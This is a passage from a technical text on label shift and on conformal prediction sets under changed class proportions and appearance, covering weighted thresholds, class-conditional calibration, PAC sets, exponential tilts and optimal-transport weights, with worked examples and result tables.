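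Both datasets have only ten classes, which modern networks separate well, and LEIP depends on that separation. In the example with 90% recall, LEIP would estimate the share of class 1 at 66% instead of 70%, because no correction is large enough to change the most probable class of any image. More data would not remove this error, whereas BBSE and calibrated EM would converge to 70%. The results are therefore weak evidence that LEIP would work for tasks such as grading retinal disease, where neighbouring classes overlap.

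All these methods estimate one set of proportions from a batch of images, but the mix of species at a wildlife camera may change from week to week. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer time window reduces noise but makes the estimate less current. If shifts are occasional, they suggest correcting only after a statistical test detects a change in the classifier's outputs. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) is a recent attempt to track changing proportions.

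### When the proportions can be recovered

Under label shift, unlabelled images determine the class proportions if two further conditions hold. The source must contain every class that occurs in the target, and the per-class output distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Garg and colleagues prove that only one set of weights then reproduces the target outputs.

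Suppose a classifier's outputs for badgers have the same distribution as its outputs for an equal mixture of deer and foxes. Replacing 10 deer and 10 foxes with 20 badgers would leave the overall distribution of outputs unchanged, so nobody could detect the change from those outputs, however many unlabelled images they had. For a canonically calibrated classifier, the output distributions of the classes are linearly independent exactly when the soft confusion matrix is invertible, so EM and soft BBSE have the same requirement. A developer can check this requirement on labelled source images before deployment.

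A class can also be present in the source but missing from the model's outputs. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* notes that EM only rescales probabilities, so a class with zero probability for an image stays at zero, whatever the new proportions.

New classes are harder to notice. Suppose classes 1 and 0 each make up 40% of the target images, and the other 20% show a species that was absent from the source. If the classifier has 90% recall on both known classes and assigns every image of the new species to class 1, it predicts class 1 for 60% of the images. BBSE then estimates weights of 1.25 for class 1 and 0.75 for class 0, which puts the share of class 1 at 62.5% instead of the true 40%. The new class is hard to detect from this result because the equations have an exact solution and the weights are plausible.

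Lipton and colleagues propose checking for label shift by reweighting the source images with the estimated weights and comparing their features, not just their predicted classes, with those of the target images. A difference too large to be explained by sampling error is evidence against label shift. It may come from a new class or from a change in appearance, and a change in appearance also invalidates the source confusion matrix.

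## Reweighting prediction sets for changed class proportions

Label shift can lower coverage because the calibration set contains the classes in the wrong proportions. Podkopaev and Ramdas correct the proportions with class weights. They use a version of weighted conformal prediction, a method first developed for covariate shift. If the weights are exact, the prediction sets' average coverage on the target distribution is at least the chosen level.

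### The weighted threshold

The method changes only how the threshold is chosen:

1. Compute the score of each calibration image for its true class, as before, and give the score the weight w(y) of that class.
2. To test whether candidate class y belongs in the set for a new image, add one more entry with weight w(y) and the highest possible score.
3. Starting from the smallest score, add up the weights until they reach a share 1 − α of the total, including the extra entry. The score at that point is the threshold for y.
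4. Include y if its score for the new image is at or below the threshold.

Equal weights give the ordinary threshold, since the extra entry then accounts for the 1 in n + 1.

Suppose α = 0.2 and there are nine calibration images. Six belong to class A and have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Three belong to class B and have scores of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. In the target data, A's share falls from two thirds to one third and B's rises from one third to two thirds, so the weights are 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

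| | Without weights | Weighted, candidate A | Weighted, candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total up to score 0.40 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total up to score 0.50 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total up to score 0.70 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Total up to score 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total with the extra entry | 10 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 80% of that total | 8 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The old threshold of 0.70 covers all six class A calibration images but only two of the three from class B, which gives 78% coverage at the target proportions. Weighting raises the threshold to 0.90 for both candidates.

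The two candidates need different totals because the extra entry stands for the new image, whose class is unknown. That entry has a weight of 0.5 if the image belongs to A and 2 if it belongs to B. Under covariate shift, both candidates have the same total because the weights depend on the image, which the user can see.

Both totals lead to the same threshold in this example, but they would not with a 90% target. Candidate A would need a weight of 8.55 and keep the threshold of 0.90. Candidate B would need 9.9, which is more than the total weight of the calibration scores, so every prediction set would include B. The same happens at this target to any class whose weight is more than a ninth of the total weight of the calibration images. With thousands of calibration images, the candidate's extra entry rarely makes a noticeable difference.

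Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, so only their ratios have to be right.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof extends the ranking argument for ordinary split conformal prediction. Imagine the n calibration images and the new image in one shuffled pile, each with its true label, and no sign of which one is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under label shift, the case in which pair i is new has a probability density of q(x_i, y_i) times the product of p(x_j, y_j) over all the other pairs. Dividing by the product of p over the whole pile, which is the same in every case, leaves

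q(x_i, y_i) / p(x_i, y_i) = q(y_i) p(x_i|y_i) / [p(y_i) p(x_i|y_i)] = w(y_i).

Pair i is therefore the new one with probability w(y_i) / Σ_j w(y_j). Such data are "weighted exchangeable", which means that their joint density is the product of one weight per item and a function that does not depend on the order of the items.

The new image's score is thus drawn at random from the n + 1 scores in the pile, with these probabilities. It is therefore at or below the pile's weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α, by the definition of that quantile.

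That quantile depends on the new image's class and score. The class is unknown, so the method tests each candidate class using the weight that would be correct if that candidate were the true class. Coverage depends only on whether the true class passes its test, and that test uses the correct weight.

Replacing the new score with the highest possible value doesn't change the result of the test. If the score is above the quantile, raising it further doesn't change the quantile. If the score is at or below the quantile, raising it can't lower the quantile, so the class still passes.

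Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same result for any shift with a known, finite ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y), so the weights can depend on the image as well as the class. Label shift is the easier case because the ratio takes only one value per class.

### Two tests of the method

In the three-cloud simulation described earlier, the class weights are 3, 1/3 and 5/3. Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Weighting restored the coverage that the uncorrected sets had lost, whether the weights were the true ones or were estimated by BBSE from unlabelled data.

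They also used real data on white wines, with quality ratings of 5, 6 and 7 as the classes and 11 measured features as the input. The class proportions changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. With the true weights, coverage closely matched the nominal level. It was slightly worse with estimated weights and much worse without correction.

Only about 100 wines were available for calibration. About ten of them belonged to the first class, whose weight was 4, so those ten accounted for 40% of the total weight. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 45. The weighted threshold is therefore roughly as noisy as an unweighted threshold computed from 45 wines.

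### Classes that the sets still miss

Weighting restores only average coverage. If the average is exactly 1 − α, a class that makes up a share q(y) of the target data can have coverage as low as 1 − α/q(y), or zero if its share is α or less.

In the deer and fox example, the uncorrected sets covered 99% of the deer and 70% of the foxes. At the site with 70% foxes, weighting raises the threshold, since the sets must cover at least 86% of the foxes to average 90%. At the site with 90% deer, the uncorrected average was 96.1%, so weighting lowers the threshold to make the sets smaller. Coverage might then be 95% for deer and 45% for foxes, which averages the intended 90%. But the sets would miss 55% of the foxes instead of 30%, so the correction would hurt someone who runs the cameras to find foxes.

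### A separate threshold for each class

The alternative is to calibrate each class separately, which is called label-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction. The threshold for class y is computed in the usual way, but only from the calibration images of that class.

Under label shift, a new fox photograph is exchangeable with the foxes in the calibration set, so at least 90% of foxes are covered. The same is true of deer, so any mixture of the two also has at least 90% coverage. The method needs no weights or unlabelled target images, and its guarantee is exact in finite samples. It also allows a different error rate for each class, so a skin clinic could accept missing 10% of moles but only 2% of melanomas.

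Each class now needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration images of its own to get a finite threshold. That is 9 images for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 49 for 98%. A class with fewer images appears in every prediction set. In the worked example, α = 0.2, so the minimum is four. Class A has six images and gets a threshold of 0.40, but class B has only three, so every set includes B.

With nine images of a class, the threshold is finite but unstable. It is the largest of the nine scores, so there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that coverage of that class is below 80%.

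Podkopaev and Ramdas compared set sizes in the three-cloud simulation with a 90% target:

- With about 350 calibration points and no shift, class-by-class thresholds gave larger sets than a single threshold. Many of the larger sets had gained the rarest class.
- With the same number of points and a label shift, class-by-class thresholds and weighting with the true weights gave sets of similar average size.
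- With only about 100 calibration points, class-by-class sets were larger under the shift.

The rarest class probably explains much of the last result. It makes up 10% of the source data, so about a third of random 100-point calibration sets contain fewer than nine examples of it. When that happens, every prediction set includes the class.

The gap in data requirements can be much wider. Li and colleagues used photographs of street objects from nuImages, a driving dataset, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Trailers make up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, so their weight is about 26. A random Singapore sample would need about 6,200 objects to contain nine trailers on average. Weighting can give a finite threshold for trailers with about 230 objects, but a sample of that size would probably contain no trailers, so the threshold would reflect the scores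 of other classes.

Class-by-class thresholds are therefore better when every class has plenty of calibration images or when missing a particular class would have serious consequences. Weighting is more practical when there are many classes with few calibration images each, as long as average coverage is enough.

### Undercoverage from estimated weights

The guarantee for weighting assumes exact weights. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage is at least 1 − α in the limit as the samples used to estimate the weights grow.

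This result also requires that the running total of the weights not equal exactly 1 − α at any score. The worked example breaks this condition when there is no shift. With equal weights, the total up to 0.70 is exactly 80%, so the threshold is 0.70. If the estimated weight of B is even slightly higher than that of A, the threshold jumps to 0.90. More data would reduce the error in the weights but not the size of the jump. Such exact ties should be rare in practice.

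Small samples are a more common problem. With 100 labelled source examples and 100 unlabelled target examples, Li and colleagues found significant undercoverage when they used estimated weights. Average coverage over 1,000 repetitions was below the 90% target, although the weight estimates were unbiased, whereas coverage with the true weights was centred on 90%. Errors in the weights probably don't average out because a threshold that is too high can add at most 10 points of coverage, while one that is too low can lose far more.

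### PAC prediction sets

One remedy is to find a range of plausible weights and choose a threshold that is safe for all of them. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with a stricter "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage can be much lower with an unlucky calibration set. A PAC guarantee limits how often this happens. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the sets miss the true class for at most a share ε of target images.

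Si and colleagues derive a range for each weight from the BBSE equations Cw = q, where C is the source confusion matrix, w contains the weights, and q contains the predicted class shares on the target. They first compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and q. They then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, using intervals in place of numbers. At each step, they calculate the lowest and highest possible results from the interval endpoints. The final intervals contain all the true weights whenever the original intervals contain all the true entries of C and q.

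With ten classes, 110 intervals must all contain their true values at once, so each needs a very high confidence level and is therefore wide. The elimination also requires some lower endpoints to stay above zero, which usually requires a classifier that is reasonably accurate for every class. If any of those endpoints fails to stay above zero, the algorithm returns no result.

Rejection sampling then turns the source images into a sample from the target. If the weights are known, it keeps each calibration image of class y with probability w(y)/b, where b is the largest weight. With weights of 0.5 for class A and 2 for class B, it keeps a quarter of the A images, on average, and every B image. From six A images and three B images, it keeps an average of 1.5 and 3, which matches the target proportions of one third and two thirds.

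The threshold then has to limit the number of kept images whose sets miss the true class. With 1,000 kept images, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0005, the binomial distribution allows only about 70 misses instead of 100, which leaves a safety margin for unlucky samples. Because the true weights are unknown, the method uses the most conservative threshold over all weights within the intervals.

Si and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, with 100 repetitions each and δ = 0.0005. In each case, one class became much more common.

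| Dataset | Classes | Share of the class that grew | Labelled source images | Unlabelled target images | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% to 40% | 27,000 | 19,997 | 10% |
| Entity-13 | 13 | 7.7% to 43.7% | 52,000 | 21,000 | 10% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 6 | 4.5% to 44.5% | 67,200 | 35,200 | 30% |

Entity-13 groups ImageNet photographs into broad categories, and the six classes of ChestX-ray14 are findings such as lung nodules. The method met its guarantee on all three datasets.

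Its prediction sets were also smaller than those of a simpler method that has the same guarantee but divides the tolerated error by the largest plausible weight. For CIFAR-10 that weight is at least 4, so the simpler method allows an error rate of at most 2.5% on the source data. For the chest X-rays, it allows about 3% instead of 30%. The difference in set size disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the class grew only from 10% to 18.2%. The largest weight was then 1.8, and the intervals were wide compared with the shift.

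A version that treated estimated weights as exact didn't meet the guarantee, which is good evidence that errors in the weights matter even with tens of thousands of images. Weighted conformal prediction also failed, but this is weak evidence against it, because it aims for 90% coverage only on average. Its coverage will often be slightly lower for a particular calibration set, so it can't pass a test that allows a shortfall only once in 2,000 samples.

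On tabular heart disease data, Si and colleagues also tried a PAC version of class-by-class thresholds. It roughly met the guarantee but gave larger prediction sets than their own method.

### Tighter regions for the weights

Interval elimination makes the range of weights wider than necessary. Li and colleagues start from the same intervals for C and q but keep every weight vector that could solve the equations for some values within them. Since weights can't be negative, this amounts to two conditions for each predicted class i:

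Σ_j (lower limit of C_ij) · w(j) ≤ upper limit of q_i

Σ_j (upper limit of C_ij) · w(j) ≥ lower limit of q_i.

These conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight.

Their two-class example shows how the two methods differ. The first row of C has entries in the intervals 0.3–0.4 and 0.1–0.2, and the second row has entries in 0–0.1 and 0.4–0.6. The predicted shares lie in 0.6–0.7 and 0.3–0.4. The two methods give the following ranges.

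| | Interval elimination | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of class 1 | 0.90 to 2.30 | 1.00 to 2.29 |
| Weight of class 2 | 0.11 to 1.20 | 0.12 to 1.00 |

Elimination gives 1.20 for w(2) by using 0.1 for a matrix entry in one step and 0 for the same entry in another, but no single matrix can have both values. The second row of conditions requires 0.4 · w(2) to be at most 0.4, so w(2) cannot exceed 1.00.

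The difference in interval length grows with the number of classes. In simulations with two classes, the intervals from elimination were about 1.2 times as long as those from linear programming. With 200 or more classes, they were about 1,900 times as long, too long to be useful. Linear programming took less than two seconds with 500 classes.

Even these intervals allow impossible combinations of weights. In the example, the two weights can't both be at their upper limits, since 0.3 × 2.29 + 0.1 × 1.00 is 0.79, above the limit of 0.7 for the first predicted share. The region that satisfies all the conditions excludes such combinations, so it is smaller than the box formed by the separate intervals.

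To build prediction sets, Li and colleagues compute the weighted conformal threshold for all weights in the region and use the highest. If the region contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, average coverage is at least 1 − α − δ. They chose δ = 1/5,000, so a 90% target guarantees average coverage of at least 89.98%. They could compute the highest threshold exactly for the box, but for the full region they used the highest value among 1,000 random points. That value may be below the true maximum, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the full-region results.

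### Results on images

Li and colleagues tested the regions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two datasets that include news text, with ten classifiers per dataset and seven levels of label shift. They estimated the weights using between 1,000 and 8,000 examples from each distribution, and computed the conformal scores on a separate set of 5,000 labelled examples.

Linear programming gave shorter weight intervals than elimination, and the full region was only a small part of the box. Using the estimated weights alone led to undercoverage under the most extreme shifts, where one class made up about 94% or 99% of the target in the ten-class design. The full region and both kinds of box kept coverage above 90%, but the boxes gave substantially larger sets, while those from the full region were nearly as small as those from the true weights. Li and colleagues describe these patterns in detail for one of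 the news datasets and report similar ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The street objects from nuImages were a harder test because the shift between Singapore and Boston was real. Coverage was below 90% even with weights computed from the true class proportions. Exact weights guarantee 90% under label shift, so the shortfall suggests that objects of the same class looked different in the two cities. All three regions still kept coverage above 90%.

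A simulation with five classes indicates why. Li and colleagues compared a pure label shift with a shift in which the points of each class were also more spread out in the target data. The table gives average coverage at a nominal level of 90%.

| Sample size for the weights | Label shift only: estimated weights | Label shift only: linear-programming box | Wider classes too: estimated weights | Wider classes too: linear-programming box |
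|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

With a pure label shift, more data reduced the box's average set size from 1.87 classes to 1.65, close to the 1.62 with true weights. When the images within each class had also changed, the true weights gave only about 87% coverage. In small samples, the box kept coverage above 90% only because the uncertainty about the weights happened to be large enough to offset the error from this second change. With 100,000 examples, the weights were almost exact and coverage fell to 87.7%.

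## Correcting for changed appearance and changed class proportions together

In the five-class simulation, coverage was 87% instead of 90% once the points within each class had spread out, even with exact class weights. With real images the weights would also be wrong, because BBSE and EM both infer class proportions from the classifier's outputs, and a change in appearance alters those outputs.

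### When blur looks like a change in class proportions

In the two-class example, the classes are equally common and both have 90% recall. Suppose the animals of class 1 move quickly, and a new camera with a slower shutter blurs them, so that recall for class 1 drops to 60%. Each class still makes up half of the target. The classifier assigns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of the images to class 1. BBSE still uses the source confusion matrix, so it estimates class 1's share at (0.35 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 31%. The weights are 0.625 for class 1 and 1.375 for class 0. They are positive and solve the equations exactly, so the error can't be detected from the calculation.

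If the classifier outputs 90% for the class it predicts, the correction makes both of its probabilities worse.

| Predicted class | Stated probability of class 1 | After the BBSE correction | Actual share of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Class 0 | 10% | 5% | 31% |

The weights don't improve the prediction sets either. The sets now miss class 1 more often than the other class, but its calibration images get less than half the weight of the others. If both classes had the same distribution of scores on the source, the weights barely move the threshold and the undercoverage remains. If class 1 already had the higher scores, the weights lower the threshold and its coverage falls further.

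### Weighting by the image ratio

The standard correction for covariate shift gives each calibration image the weight q(x)/p(x) and then uses the same weighted quantile as before. This ratio is unknown for real images, so it has to be estimated from unlabelled source and target images. One approach is to train a second classifier to tell target images from source images. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image a probability η of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is η/(1 − η).

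An image with η = 80% gets a weight of 4, and one with η = 99.9% gets a weight of 999. If one calibration image in 1,000 has a weight of 999 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4. A change of camera is likely to make the two kinds of image easy to separate, and the better the second classifier separates them, the more the threshold depends on a few calibration images.

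In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) use kernel mean matching to try to avoid such extreme weights. Without estimating the two densities, their method chooses weights that match the average features of the calibration data to those of the target data as closely as possible, with each weight capped (at 30 in their tests). They prove that the coverage error is at most the sum of two main terms and a small approximation error. The first term grows with the remaining mismatch between the averages. The second shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, but even when that size is 1,000, it allows an error of about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence.

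A selective version also drops target cases with too few similar source cases and makes no prediction for them. The tests used molecules instead of images. The table gives the gap between nominal and actual coverage, in percentage points, averaged over nominal levels from 50% to 90%.

| Method | Does the molecule inhibit HIV? | Does it enter the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 18.5 | 42.4 |
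| Weights from a second classifier | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| Kernel mean matching | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| Selective version | 1.3 | 21.3 |

On the HIV data, weights from a second classifier were worse than no weights. The selective version did best on all five datasets, but it was set to keep only half of the test molecules, presumably the half that was easier to correct for, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Laghuvarapu and colleagues say other types of data remain to be tested. The features they used had only 64 dimensions, far fewer than a photograph has pixels.

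Correia and Louizos tried to learn the ratio for photographs. Learning it directly from the images proved difficult, so they used the vector of class scores instead. This makes the problem easier, but the covariate shift assumption may no longer hold once scores replace images.

Even a perfect image ratio corrects only the distribution of images. In the earlier pneumonia example, image weights reproduce the larger share of X-rays with an opacity but keep the old probability of pneumonia for each kind of X-ray. The weighted calibration set therefore contains about 16% pneumonia cases instead of 30%. Its coverage estimate is too high, at 98.3% instead of 94.0%, as was the estimate from the model's own probabilities.

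Image weights also fall short when a change in appearance alters q(y|x), as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* notes.

### Weights for both changes

What does work in general is the joint ratio, which can be written in two ways:

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = w(y) · q(x|y)/p(x|y) = [q(x)/p(x)] · [q(y|x)/p(y|x)].

Class weights leave out the change in the distribution of images within each class, and image weights leave out the change in class probabilities given the image. By the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues mentioned earlier, weighting by the full ratio restores average coverage of at least 1 − α if that ratio is known and finite.

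The blurred-class example shows how much class weights can differ from the joint ratio. The table treats the predicted class as the classifier's only output.

| True class | Predicted class | Source share | Target share | Joint ratio | BBSE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 20% | 4 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1.375 |

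Only the misclassified images in class 1 need extra weight. A single weight for class 1 cannot give those images more weight and the other images in the class less.

Wrong weights have a limited cost. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, gives the bound

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d, where d = ½ E_p |true weight − estimated weight|.

Here d is the total variation distance between the real target and the target implied by the estimated weights. The sets have their nominal coverage on the implied target. The probability of any event differs by at most d between the two targets, so coverage on the real target can fall below the nominal level by at most d. In the example, d is 0.15 with no weights and about 0.19 with the BBSE weights. With nominal coverage of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is 75% without the correction and 71% with it.

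Actual coverage is usually better than the bound, because an error in a weight affects coverage only where the sets miss the true class. Choi shows that the change in the miss rate is the source average of (true weight − estimated weight) × (probability of a miss), so underestimating the weight of images that the sets always cover adds nothing to the miss rate.

The joint ratio is hard to estimate without target labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider this feasible mainly for pure covariate shift, where the ratio depends only on the image, and pure label shift, where it depends only on the class. Any method that corrects for both shifts at once needs a further assumption about how they are related.

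### Exponential tilts

Maity and colleagues proposed one such assumption for classification in 2023, and Choi applies it to prediction sets. The weight of an image x in class k is taken to be proportional to

exp(a_k + b_k · T(x)),

where T(x) is a list of features of the image. The constant a_k changes how common class k is, and the coefficients b_k change which images of that class are common. If every b_k is zero, this is label shift. If the constants and coefficients are the same for all classes, it is a covariate shift.

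Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. For a trial set of coefficients, multiply the classifier's source probability for each class by that class's tilt, and add up the products. After normalisation, the sum is the image ratio q(x)/p(x) that these coefficients imply.
2. Compute the average logarithm of this ratio over the unlabelled target images. The higher it is, the better the implied image distribution matches the real one.
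3. Adjust the coefficients to maximise this average, minus a penalty for large coefficients.

If every b_k is fixed at zero and the penalty is removed, the criterion is the likelihood that EM maximises for label shift. The method can therefore be seen as an extension of EM, and it too relies on the classifier's source probabilities being right. It has many more coefficients to fit than EM, and would have about two million with 1,000 classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

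Weights can match the target images well and still be wrong. Suppose classes 0 and 1 are normally distributed on a line, with unit variance and centres at −1 and 1. Weighting a class by exp(bx) moves its centre by b, so coefficients of 2 for class 0 and −2 for class 1 swap the two classes. If the classes are equally common, the overall distribution of points stays exactly the same. Unlabelled points alone can't be used to distinguish this complete exchange of labels from no shift at all. One can rule it out only by assumption, for instance by limiting every coefficient to between −1.5 and 1.5, as Choi does in his classification test.

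Correcting for both changes by reweighting depends on three conditions that are easy to confuse. The model of the shift must be able to represent the real shift, only one set of weights within that model may reproduce the target images, and the samples must be large enough to find those weights.

### Choi's three-class test

The first test uses simulated points from three round clouds. In the target data, the clouds are closer together, which makes the classes harder to separate, and the class proportions change from 36%, 34% and 30% to roughly 43%, 36% and 21%. The model can represent this shift exactly, and the limits on the coefficients leave only one solution. Choi fitted the weights with 2,000 labelled source points and 5,000 unlabelled target points, aimed for 90% coverage, and averaged the results over 30 repetitions.

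He also tested using the fitted tilt to correct the classifier's probabilities before computing the scores. Under label shift, this correction is the usual multiplication by class weights.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no weights | 77.5% | 0.91 |
| Fitted weights | 92.4% | 1.45 |
| Fitted weights and tilted scores | 81.4% | 1.22 |
| True weights | 90.3% | 1.25 |
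| True weights and tilted scores | 90.3% | 1.20 |

Weighting alone raised coverage to 92.4%, which more than recovered the loss, but this doesn't show that the weights were accurate. Their average error d was 0.187, so the guaranteed coverage was only about 71%, and the prediction sets were 16% larger than with the true weights.

Tilting the scores with these inaccurate weights lowered coverage by 11 points. Both methods have the same weights and the same bound, so the difference comes from which points the sets miss. If the fitted tilt gives a group of target points too little weight in calibration, tilted scores can also make the sets more likely to omit the true class for those points. The reported standard error implies that coverage also varied by about 11 points from one repetition to the next.

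### Correcting the two changes in turn

In the second test, the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the prediction set is one or two intervals. The outcomes cluster around one negative and one positive value. One input determines how noisy the outcome is, and another indicates which cluster is more likely. In the target data, inputs with noisy outcomes are more common, and the share of positive outcomes rises from 22% to 75%.

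Because these two changes are separable, Choi could also estimate them one after the other:

1. Estimate the change in the noise input by matching its average on the target, and weight the source data accordingly.
2. Treat the two clusters as classes, and apply soft BBSE to the weighted source data to estimate the new share of positive outcomes.

| Method | Coverage | Total length of the set |
|---|---|---|
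| Standard, no weights | 75.5% | 1.49 |
| Input weights only | 81.5% | 1.73 |
| Joint weights | 90.4% | 2.19 |
| Joint weights and tilted scores | 89.9% | 1.53 |
| Two-stage weights | 90.2% | 2.18 |
| Two-stage weights and tilted scores | 90.2% | 1.54 |

Correcting only for the change in inputs recovered less than half of the lost coverage. The exponential tilt and the simpler two-stage method did about equally well. Here, tilting the scores shortened the sets by about 30% at almost the same coverage. The original model assigned low probability to positive outcomes, so untilted sets had to include many improbable values around both clusters to cover them.

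The two-stage method works because the noise input is unrelated to the cluster in the source data. For a wildlife camera, time of day could serve as the noise input only if the mix of species were the same at every hour. Choi also tried a shift in which positive outcomes became more common mainly where the inputs were noisy. Under this shift, two-stage weights gave 87.5% coverage, while a tilt that allowed for the interaction gave 90.0%.

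All of these methods need inputs that help predict the outcome. Choi made the inputs less predictive while keeping the share of positive outcomes and the shift in the noise input the same.

| Strength of the link | Joint weights | Joint weights, tilted scores | Two-stage weights | Two-stage weights, tilted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| One quarter | 81.9% | 73.0% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
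| None | 72.7% | 49.3% | 70.5% | 58.8% |

When the link was a quarter of its original strength, the inputs still contained information about the share of positive outcomes, as the two-stage results show, but the tilt method often failed to recover it. In 8 of 30 repetitions, it estimated that positive outcomes had become less common when they had more than tripled. With no link, the inputs contain no information about that share, and half of the estimates had the wrong sign. Using the true weights kept coverage close to 90% throughout.

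These tests are synthetic, and in most of them the assumed form of the shift was correct by design. Choi also used two real datasets, neither of which contains images. In the first, the task is to identify six gases from chemical sensors whose readings drifted over time. Weighting alone gave 91.1% and 91.3% coverage on the last two batches, but tilting the scores lowered this to 74.0% and 83.0%. The second covers crime rates in American communities, with each region in turn as the target. Weighting improved coverage in the West and South, although every method fell short of 90% in the South. Tilting had no consistent benefit. Joint weights therefore look promising when their assumptions are plausible, but tilting the scores is risky without target labels to check the results.

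### Weights from optimal transport

Other methods correct coverage without trying to identify the shift. Correia and Louizos use the fact that coverage depends only on the distribution of true-class scores. If they could weight the calibration scores to match the target's distribution of true-class scores, the threshold would be right whatever caused the shift.

The true classes of the target images are unknown, but the classifier gives each image a score for every possible class. Suppose the score is one minus the predicted probability, and an image is rated 70% fox, 20% badger and 10% cat. Its true-class score must be 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9. The real distribution of true-class scores across all the images therefore lies between the distribution of their lowest scores and the distribution of their highest scores.

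A second version uses a narrower range. It sets the lower end by drawing a class for each image from the classifier's probabilities, as if they were correct, and the upper end by drawing a class completely at random, as if those probabilities carried no information. The real distribution usually lies between these two, but is not guaranteed to.

The method then adjusts the calibration weights to minimise an upper bound on the average coverage error over all possible targets. The bound uses optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match another. The bound penalises a weighted distribution that lies outside the range. Inside the range, the distances to the two ends add up to the same total wherever the distribution lies, so they don't identify the right position. The outcome depends heavily on how well the range was chosen.

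On iWildCam, where the cameras really differed, the second version raised coverage from 79.6% to 88.2% using 300 labelled source images and 300 unlabelled target images. With only 30 labelled images, coverage improved little, and increasing the number of unlabelled images beyond 1,000 brought no further gain.

### Thresholds scaled by entropy

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler adjustment in 2024. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The method takes a high quantile of the entropy over the target images. If this quantile is above 1, the probability a class needs to be included in a prediction set is divided by it. For example, a threshold of 15% becomes 5% when the quantile is 3. This assumes that a classifier will be less certain about unfamiliar images, so its prediction sets should grow. The method doesn't guarantee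 that they grow by the right amount, and it makes no correction when the classifier is confidently wrong.

Correia and Louizos compared these methods on ImageNet-C with a 90% coverage target. The first table gives average coverage over the 15 corruptions, without and then with added label shift.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.7% / 79.2% | 58.7% / 59.2% | 29.8% / 29.8% |
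| Estimated image ratio | 84.0% / 84.2% | 71.7% / 72.7% | 48.2% / 47.9% |
| Entropy scaling | 96.6% / 79.2% | 93.7% / 59.7% | 86.1% / 31.2% |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 92.7% / 92.3% | 89.4% / 89.5% | 74.7% / 75.3% |
| Optimal transport, drawn classes | 94.8% / 94.8% | 93.5% / 93.1% | 84.0% / 84.5% |
| Calibrated on labelled target images | 89.8% / 90.3% | 89.9% / 90.2% | 89.7% / 90.5% |

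The second table gives the average number of classes in a set, out of 1,000.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.3 / 3.2 | 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Estimated image ratio | 5.3 / 6.0 | 12.7 / 13.9 | 29.4 / 29.3 |
| Entropy scaling | 42.4 / 2.7 | 119.3 / 3.4 | 282.0 / 4.1 |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 17.8 / 16.7 | 72.2 / 70.4 | 151.4 / 150.0 |
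| Optimal transport, drawn classes | 29.4 / 29.7 | 123.3 / 125.8 | 265.5 / 267.4 |
| Calibrated on labelled target images | 10.7 / 15.0 | 80.1 / 88.1 | 338.6 / 349.0 |

The optimal-transport weights recovered most of the lost coverage, but coverage was above the target at severity 1 and below it at severity 5. At severity 1, the version with drawn classes returned almost three times as many classes as necessary. In a separate breakdown by corruption, which has a slightly lower average, this version's coverage at severity 5 ranged from 62% for one type of noise to 96% for brightened images. Correia and Louizos ran the optimisation for 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 steps depending on the severity, which a user with only unlabelled images would have to guess.

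Similar results with and without label shift don't prove that the weights correct for label shift, since the uncorrected averages barely differ either.

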